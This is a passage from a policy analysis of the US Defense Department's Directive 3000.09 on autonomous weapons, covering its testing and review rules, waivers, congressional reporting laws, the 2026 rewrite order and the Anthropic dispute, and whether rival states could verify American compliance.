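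Directive 3000.09 lays out a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, in which a person selects each target or target group.

The 2023 definition shortens the 2012 definition's "human operator" to "operator". This changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

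### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Weapons must go through verification, which checks that the hardware and software meet their specifications, and validation, which checks that they suit their intended use. They must also go through realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Testers have to look for emergent behaviour, which nobody planned and which may appear only in a complicated environment.

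The weapon has to work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". Testing it repeatedly against the same inflatable tank would be a poor test, because a real enemy would change the decoy once it stopped working. The 2023 version specifies adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers presumably don't need to prepare for every imaginable trick.

The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee that a drone will never misidentify a target, but the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is enough. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't state any.

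The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the highest error rate considered acceptable. If a drone passes 100 independent decoy trials without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flawless trials. Either programme could count as rigorous, but the second would take far longer.

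Testers must verify that a weapon's AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data. Semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster acquisition procedures also need testing.

### Limits of time and area

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and geographic area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added area and other environmental and operational constraints.

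Suppose a commander sends the tank-hunting drone to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes, and it finds nothing. It must then break off or request new instructions. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't request them and must break off. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander might have the drone search a much larger area for a whole day.

The older Department of Defense text explicitly required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that they would not choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits this rule. The effect may be small, because a drone intended to choose its own targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. But engineers could test compliance with the old rule by cutting the radio link and watching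 what the drone did, whereas the new wording relies more on what the drone's developers intend.

### Retesting after changes

After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires further tests to make sure that changes have not degraded critical safety features. For example, a software update that helps a drone to recognise camouflaged tanks might also make it more likely to attack tractors.

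The tests also have to identify new operating states. A drone might have states for searching, attacking and returning, for example, and an update might add one in which it waits on the ground for a target to pass. Testers would then have to study how the drone behaves while waiting. If the update changes how the drone moves from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again.

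The 2012 version required tests of every new or revised state. The 2023 version requires whatever "appropriate and tailored" tests the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation orders, which gives that official more discretion. But it also adds a duty to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings. If an enemy introduces a new type of decoy, the drone may need more testing even if its software hasn't changed.

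### The AI principles

The 2023 version also applies the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which did not exist in 2012:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
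- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The last principle has the clearest consequences for design. A drone that is out of radio contact can't receive an order to stop, so it may need to detect some faults by itself.

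Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, notes that the revised directive clearly distinguishes AI from autonomy, unlike the 2012 version. A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI, as the radar-hunting Harpy arguably was.

### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons that don't qualify for an exemption need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments.

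| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Operators and commanders have shown that they can exercise it |
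| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises the risk | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

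All three officials must approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. Before development, they must also verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The 2012 version did not list this check separately. It gave both decisions to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon has since split the acquisition under secretary's job in two.

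Four categories are exempt from this extra review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are sudden or come in large numbers, as long as they select objects and not people as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select objects as targets in order to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
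- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The 2023 version of the directive added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. This could become important as the military deploys more drone boats, because a gun that protects an uncrewed boat from incoming missiles no longer needs the senior review if an operator can stop the gun.

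The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous from the senior review, but they still need testing, legal review and approval through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures. The Congressional Research Service describes the review more loosely, as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems".

### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries in the table requests it. The directive doesn't define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

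The 2012 waiver clause did not let the deputy secretary waive legal review. The 2023 clause drops that exception, but this loosens the rules less than it appears to, because the waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, and a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The rules on human judgment and testing are also in other parts of the directive. Read literally, the directive therefore lets an urgently needed weapon skip review by the three senior officials but still requires testing and legal review. In practice, testing may still be less rigorous, because no senior official has to check it before troops receive the weapon.

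### A loitering munition goes through the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. They could apply it, for example, to a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target.

1. In the original version, an operator picks out a tank on a screen, and the munition homes in on it. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could do this even after losing their data link. The munition is semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need senior review. Officials should document why it is exempt, once before formal development and once before fielding, under a requirement that the Pentagon added in 2023.
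2. The manufacturer then offers software that lets the munition search a five-kilometre square and attack any tank of a particular model. That makes it autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group" under the 2023 text. The 2012 text didn't define the term, and a developer might have argued that the operator had selected the whole group in advance.
3. No exemption applies. The munition is lethal, and it attacks enemy forces instead of defending a base or vehicle. Adding an operator who can call off an attack would make it operator-supervised but wouldn't exempt it, because that category has an exemption only for defence.
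4. Before formal development of the upgrade, the three officials examine the design. They might ask whether the munition will turn back at the edge of its square, and how it will treat a tank parked beside a hospital. If they refuse, development stops.
5. Before fielding, the second group of officials looks at the test results, the operators' training and the completed legal review. Their approval lets the weapon enter service.
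6. A year later, the army wants the munition to hunt air-defence trucks in a city. If the new targets and surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved, the munition has to go through both stages again.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer installs the new software but the army plans to use only the original mode. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the army intends to use the munition, so it might still apply. A real example is the Altius, whose operators reportedly approve each target. A commander who later wanted to switch on the autonomous mode would need specific approval.

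Just Security describes another difficult case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The original formation was a specific target group, but it's unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. It's also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm attacks the wrong vehicle.

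Under the directive, a fire-and-forget missile that locks on to a target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if troops follow procedures that maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones the operator selected. The missile can therefore be exempt from senior review because of how its crew aims it, even if its seeker could not tell the selected tank from another one nearby.

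### What lies outside the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems that are not weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that when the revision came out, Horowitz said other policies already governed cyber systems and the department had not thought a new requirement necessary.

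Early research needs no senior approval, because the first review isn't required until just before formal development. A laboratory doesn't need permission from the three officials to build and fly an experimental drone that picks its own targets, although the directive's general design rules still apply. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so the CIA and other agencies outside it would need their own rules.

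Targeting software is a more serious gap. An AI system may combine satellite images and intelligence reports, then recommend a building for attack with an ordinary guided bomb. The bomb is semi-autonomous at most, and the software may not count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should cover software that can select targets and direct weapons against them, but that people still take it to mean drones and munitions. The paper proposes extending the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

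Even that change would leave out software that only makes recommendations to a person. Such software can still contribute to mistakes if people trust it too readily or if its data are wrong. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The case shows that a fatal error can occur before anyone launches a weapon, though it doesn't show that AI caused this one. In a letter to the defence secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons.

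### Critics and drafters

Human Rights Watch (2023), which has campaigned on the issue with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, accepts that the directive shows the department is serious about having policies and processes in place, but calls it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The critics are right on the central point, because under the directive's text a weapon that hunts people without supervision could pass review if lawyers found it lawful and the officials at each stage approved it.

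Another critic told Breaking Defense that the directive "does nothing to curb proliferation", which is only a slight exaggeration. The directive requires approval to sell or transfer autonomous weapons to other countries, but the approval procedures already existed.

The drafters reply that a clear procedure lets the military field such weapons responsibly. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one, so developers didn't know whom to approach. The revision set up a working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff to support the senior officials and advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. Lawfare adds that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, wrongly believed the directive banned certain weapons. Scharre and Horowitz were defending texts they had worked on, but their account of the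 old procedure is plausible because the 2012 version had neither a flowchart nor a working group.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Human Rights Watch objects to what the directive permits, while the drafters are explaining how it works, so both could be right. A better procedure might lead the Pentagon to field more autonomous weapons, though with more testing. In that case the United States would give up little military advantage by following the directive, which would leave rivals little to exploit but also make the directive weak evidence of American good intentions.

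### How many weapons have officials reviewed?

There appears to be no public count of how many weapons have entered the senior review, passed it or received a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress now requires reports on approvals and deployments, but these go to its defence committees.

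Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't. It says Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon. If the jet skis chose their own targets in an attack, they would need both approvals or a waiver.

The Pentagon may well have completed no senior reviews. Guided missiles, ship defences and drones whose operators select the targets can all qualify for exemptions, so the Pentagon can use a great deal of autonomy without senior review. Officials may instead have approved several weapons in secret, or rejected some.

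## How firmly does the directive bind the United States?

Directive 3000.09 binds Pentagon officials and military officers, but the Pentagon issued it and can withdraw it. The directive works as a commitment device only to the extent that abandoning it would be difficult or damaging for the government as a whole. That depends on who can change the text, how quickly they can do it, what they would lose by doing so, and whom they must notify.

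### Who can change it

A deputy defence secretary can replace the entire directive by signing a new one. Kathleen Hicks did this in 2023 without needing a vote in Congress, and a line on the new directive's cover page cancels the 2012 version. The defence secretary or the president can also order a rewrite.

No law appears to require a waiting period before a change to the directive takes effect. A deputy secretary could delete the rule that a drone must finish its attacks within the area its commander intended, and the army could field a drone without that limit the same day if the drone had passed its other reviews. Congress might not hear about the change for 30 days. In practice, the Pentagon's many offices take months to agree on a text, but a determined secretary could shorten this process.

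Officials face no legal penalty for weakening the directive. Members of Congress, allies or voters may object, but this political pressure constrains officials only if those people find out about the change.

### Three laws about reporting

Congress has not written the directive's requirements into law. Instead, it has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that it passes every year, to make the Pentagon report on them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, trace how Congress added one reporting duty after another:

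| Law | When the Pentagon must report | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal year 2024 | Within 30 days of any change to the directive | What changed and why |
| Section 1066, fiscal year 2025 | Every year through 2029 | Its approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that skipped the senior review under a waiver |
| Section 1061, fiscal year 2026 | Within 30 days of any waiver | The reason, the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |

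All these reports go to the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate.

The waiver law is the most carefully drafted of the three. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, covers waivers under the directive "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't escape the duty to give notice by renumbering the directive. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. The law also added legal reviews to the subjects of the annual report.

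Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to notify the committees again when it extends a waiver, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report either. The Pentagon could grant a six-month waiver for the tank-hunting drone, notify the committees, and then extend the waiver for three years without a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

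### Why a report is weaker than a rule

The reporting laws don't specify what the directive must contain. The Pentagon could delete the requirement for human judgment and still comply fully with section 251 by sending the committees a letter explaining why. The committees would have no power to stop the change.

The report to Congress can also come too late for the committees to affect the decision. If the Pentagon waives the senior review on 1 March, it has until 31 March to tell Congress, and by then the drone may already have been used in a short war.

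Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress could also write the directive's requirements into law, or restrict money for developing or using autonomous weapons. Either step needs new legislation, which the president can veto. Under a reporting law, those who want to keep a rule have to assemble a majority after the Pentagon has dropped it, but putting the rule in a statute beforehand would shift that burden to those who want to drop it.

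In the prisoner's dilemma, haste brings a state one point more than care. If there were a one-in-five chance that Congress would respond to a notice with a penalty, the penalty would have to be worth more than five points to deter the Pentagon from cutting its safety margin. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an uncertain reaction is a weak deterrent. The laws still have some value, because an official who has to give Congress an unclassified reason for each waiver will probably ask for fewer frivolous ones.

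### The January memorandum

The directive came under more pressure in 2026 than it had faced before. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy memorandum that made speed the Pentagon's priority. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

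This reading is probably wrong. Human Rights Watch doesn't quote any passage that removes the requirement, and the memorandum's best-known lines are about speed and risk. In April, the Congressional Research Service still described the human-judgment rule as a current requirement. In June, a Pentagon official cited the directive to NOTUS as existing policy, and the president ordered the Pentagon to update it. Both actions would be odd if the directive's central provision had already been removed.

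Human Rights Watch has a stronger case if its claim is about how officials will apply the rule. The directive relies on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". An official deciding whether 100 decoy trials give sufficient confidence may well settle for fewer after the secretary has announced that moving too slowly is the greater danger. Congress had just taken a more balanced line on a related subject, ordering the Pentagon in the fiscal year 2026 act to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the benefits of security when setting rules for AI contractors. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the memorandum, which they read as putting speed above everything else.

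The memorandum did change the Pentagon's contracts. Hegseth required companies that sell AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic would not accept those terms. The Pentagon had awarded it and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic was willing to relax some of its usage rules for the military, but refused to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons on principle, and said that they might prove critical to national defence. He argued that the most advanced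 AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them.

The Pentagon feared that a supplier might restrict its use of a tool that troops had come to depend on. That worry grew after Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude. The department generally holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. On that view, a private company should not decide which lawful weapons the country may build.

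On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI signed a contract that allowed any lawful use.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood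 in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon broke its own directive. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The Congressional Research Service adds that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

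A rival might still learn something from it. The government was willing to give up a model that was, by Anthropic's account, the most widely used of its kind in the department, partly to keep the option of putting such models in autonomous weapons. That resembles a costly signal that the government wants to avoid restraint. The signal is ambiguous, because officials may have cared mainly about who controls military software and would perhaps have fought just as hard over any other restriction.

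The directive is not a statute, which also matters to a company that relies on an "any lawful use" clause. A weapon that skipped the senior review without a waiver would violate Pentagon policy, but might not violate any law. The directive therefore protects the company only for as long as the Pentagon chooses to keep it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. One sentence of NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance.

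In a memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The new text must account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the policies in the rest of the memorandum.

Those policies require agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. The White House asked for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Officials could cite different parts of the memorandum to justify either keeping strict decoy trials or shortening them.

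The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The White House makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but doesn't specify what an operator must decide before a weapon attacks. The Pentagon could therefore keep the phrase, define it more strictly or drop it without obviously disobeying the president.

Another clause, which seems to be a response to Anthropic, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. This makes it harder for suppliers to impose limits that the Pentagon has dropped.

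A yearly review is sensible for a technology that changes so quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on military AI could be outdated within six months. But it also gives the Pentagon a regular occasion to loosen the rules. The 2012 directive lasted more than ten years before it was replaced, so a foreign government could expect the same text to be there the next year, but it can be less sure of that now.

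### Has the Pentagon issued the new version?

The Pentagon apparently did not revise the directive within the 90 days allowed, though it's hard to be certain. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. By early December, no revised directive had appeared in public, and there was no public sign that the Pentagon had notified Congress of one.

The lack of any public mention of a report to Congress proves little by itself, because section 251 requires a report only to the committees. The Pentagon might have signed a new text and told them privately. The president also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy on military AI may be secret.

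The most likely explanation is that the revision is late. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz briefed reporters the day the Pentagon released its 2023 revision of the directive. An administration that wants to advertise its speed would have little reason to hide a finished text. A missed deadline would also not be unusual. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by the end of June that it had done so. Nobody could sue over a late revision on the basis of NSPM-11 alone, because the memorandum creates no rights that a court could enforce.

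If the revision is late, the 2023 rules remain in force but are widely expected to change. A company designing a new drone may wait for the new text or guess what it will allow.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth six questions about the Pentagon's plans and requested answers by 26 June. He asked whether foreign adversaries might provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allied governments would withdraw American access to their bases and airspace. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. NOTUS reported the following week, before the deadline, that he had not received a reply. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

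### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of the directive into law through its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which reached the full Senate's calendar on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the provisions to the Anthropic dispute, and Liang links them to wider unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

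The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Liang explains, adds practical requirements. A covered weapon would have to:

- let operators supervise it, and intervene or stop it
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

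The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomous technology to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. But it would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee based its text largely on a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would be stricter than the directive in several ways. It would require a review before prototyping, so the Pentagon could no longer wait until formal development. Each approval would expire after three years, and weapons exempt from the old review could need the new one. The review would also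 cover AI capabilities that support weapons, which might include some of the targeting software that the directive misses.

In other respects the bill is looser than the directive. One under secretary would carry out the first review, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree. The same under secretary would carry out the second review and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but would not need the vice chairman's approval.

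Coons and Reed also deal with drones that nobody watches continuously, such as a tank-hunting drone that has lost its radio link. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon from the normal rules only after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the defence committees and wait 30 days, and a single committee could block the exemption by objecting. This goes well beyond the present reporting laws, because Congress would hear before the weapon entered use and could intervene. The government might refuse to honour an objection, though, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn an executive decision by itself.

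Even a statute can leave a lot of discretion. NOTUS points out that the Senate draft doesn't define an appropriate level of human judgment. A related Senate bill, S. 4682, requires human supervision only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when "appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone that operators can't supervise and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for it.

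It is also unclear whether the power to waive the senior review in an urgent case would survive. Basumallik and colleagues find that the Senate text doesn't directly address the directive's existing waiver process.

The House version is much less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and would let the department decide most of the content. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These requirements could help investigators after an accident, but they wouldn't require more testing beforehand.

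The House approved its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By 15 October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers were still considering what to add to the bill on 3 December (The Washington Sun, December 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). So none of these provisions was law then, and negotiators could still drop the Senate's requirements in favour of the House's.

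The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges legislators to include strong safeguards in the final act. Basumallik and colleagues more cautiously suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. Their worry about outdated rules is reasonable, but an expiry date would make the law a weaker commitment. A rival deciding whether to spend five years developing a carefully tested drone would know that the American rule might last only two. Congress could compromise by making the duty to test permanent and letting only the technical details expire.

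### The test office and the new command

An administration can also weaken a rule by cutting the staff who enforce it. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. The office decides what further tests a weapon needs after a software update. Under the Senate draft, it would also have to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

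Suppose the office can now examine 30 drone updates a year, and its capacity falls in proportion to its budget. It could then examine ten. The other 20 would have to wait, get a more superficial check or go into service without one, even though the directive would not have changed. Congress sets the budget and may reject the cut, but the request is still some of the best evidence that the Pentagon will not protect testing without outside pressure.

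The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would exist mainly to get drones into service quickly. According to Vincent, its planners must talk to Congress by 31 December 2026 about the legal powers they want, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners have noted that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation.

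The command might not weaken the directive. Senators on the Armed Services Committee recommended a similar command in the same draft as their safety rules, and a single headquarters might train operators more consistently than several competing services. Under the 2023 text, its commander could not request a waiver. But the commander would be a powerful advocate for fast approval, while the office responsible for testing could be losing most of its funding.

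### Can a rival count on the directive?

On one reading of these events, a standard that each new administration can rewrite cannot reassure anyone, because a rival government plans its weapons over many years and has no reason to trust a promise that may not last beyond the next election.

This reading is right about the government's legal powers, but it exaggerates how often governments have used them. Carter signed the directive under President Obama, the first Trump administration kept it, and the Biden administration revised it without changing its central phrase. Until 2026, the directive had lasted fairly well for a document that one official could cancel.

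A rival doesn't need to be certain that the United States will take care, either. With the assurance-game payoffs and simultaneous choices, the rival does better by taking care if the United States is more likely than not to do the same. A rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs needs more confidence. Suppose it will match American decoy trials only while they continue, and values each year half as much as the one before. Each year, a review may end the American trials, and both sides would then cut their margins permanently.

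If the rival hears about the decision before making its own choice, it compares the following:

1. By stopping its trials now, it gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year, which is 3 points more than constant mutual haste would bring this year and nothing extra afterwards.
2. By continuing, it gets 4, or 2 points more than mutual haste, in every year that the American trials survive.
3. If *s* is the chance that they survive each review, the second option is worth 2/(1 − *s*/2) extra points in total.
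4. This exceeds 3 when *s* is above two-thirds.

If the rival learns of a repeal only after a year of being careful alone, the directive's chance of survival has to be above about 82 per cent for that caution to be worthwhile. In most years since 2012, a rival could reasonably have thought the chance was higher than that. That would be harder to justify in late 2026, with a rewrite overdue and another review due every year.

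Horowitz, by contrast, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially concerned about updates to the directive, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He worked for the Biden administration and was responsible for the text that Trump wants to replace, so partisan loyalty can't easily explain his optimism. His reasoning is also sound, though incomplete. An army whose drones keep mistaking inflatable decoys for tanks will want better drones, whichever party is in power, and a rival can predict this without trusting American promises.

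However, self-interest protects some rules much better than others. A commander has less reason to demand a drone that turns back at the edge of its assigned area when more targets may be just beyond it, and a human veto could be the first rule dropped in a fast-moving war. Commanders also don't control the testing budget, and the V-22 programme cut its tests even though the crews who would fly the aircraft needed it to be safe.

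Horowitz seems to accept part of this distinction. He told NOTUS that a law making people central to decisions about the use of force is "a great example" of where Congress could make a difference. Such a law would add little if the military's own interests were enough to protect human judgment.

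## Can a rival tell whether the standard is being kept?

Any government can read Directive 3000.09, but it can't easily find out whether the Pentagon follows it. Most of the evidence is in software settings, test results and senior officials' decisions, which the Pentagon keeps to itself. A rival can't reciprocate restraint it can't see. Lying is easier, as Lawfare notes, when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules for naming and shaming the liar.

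### One drone, two categories

Film of an Altius, Anduril's drone, hitting a truck would not show a rival whether an operator had approved the target or merely watched. Just Security reports that an operator approved each target in practice, but the evidence for this is Anduril's word. Anduril sells the drone, and Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

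A rival couldn't reliably tell whether a person had approved an attack by intercepting the drone's radio traffic. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could finish an attack after losing their data link, so radio silence during a strike wouldn't prove that the drone had chosen its own target. A working link wouldn't prove that anyone had used it to approve the attack, either.

Some weapons can switch between direct human control and automatic operation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended American ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to handle. A foreign inspector who examined the gun would not know which mode the crew would later use.

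Even after a weapon has been used in war, it may be unclear whether it is autonomous. A UN report in 2021 described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputes this. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, has caused similar confusion. CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but states in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. If specialists can't agree about weapons used in battle, a rival will struggle to classify one that is still on an American test range.

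A rival may also be wrong to focus on the drone, because the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets to commanders, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Even if a rival could prove that the Pentagon was following the directive, it wouldn't know how carefully the Pentagon tests those recommendations.

The naval analyst Tom Shugart sorted the features of uncrewed craft by whether another country could check them, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). A craft's position, speed, markings, radio broadcasts and routine manoeuvres are on the checkable list, and sometimes its weapons are too. Whether it is acting autonomously or under remote control is not, and neither are its instructions for responding to an attack. The same approach gives discouraging results for the directive:

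| Requirement | What a rival might see | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | How the weapon moves and when it fires | Who or what chose the target |
| Limits of time and area | A drone turning back | The limits that its commander set |
| Realistic testing | Activity at a test range and the published budget | How many trials took place and how many failed |
| Senior review | Nothing, unless officials announce it | Whether it happened, and the result |
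| Waiver of the review | The notice to Congress, if somebody publishes it | Any classified annex |

The senior review leaves the least evidence for a rival to observe. Chinese officials would struggle to tell whether the Pentagon had rejected ten dangerous weapons or had never held a review.

### In, on or out of the loop

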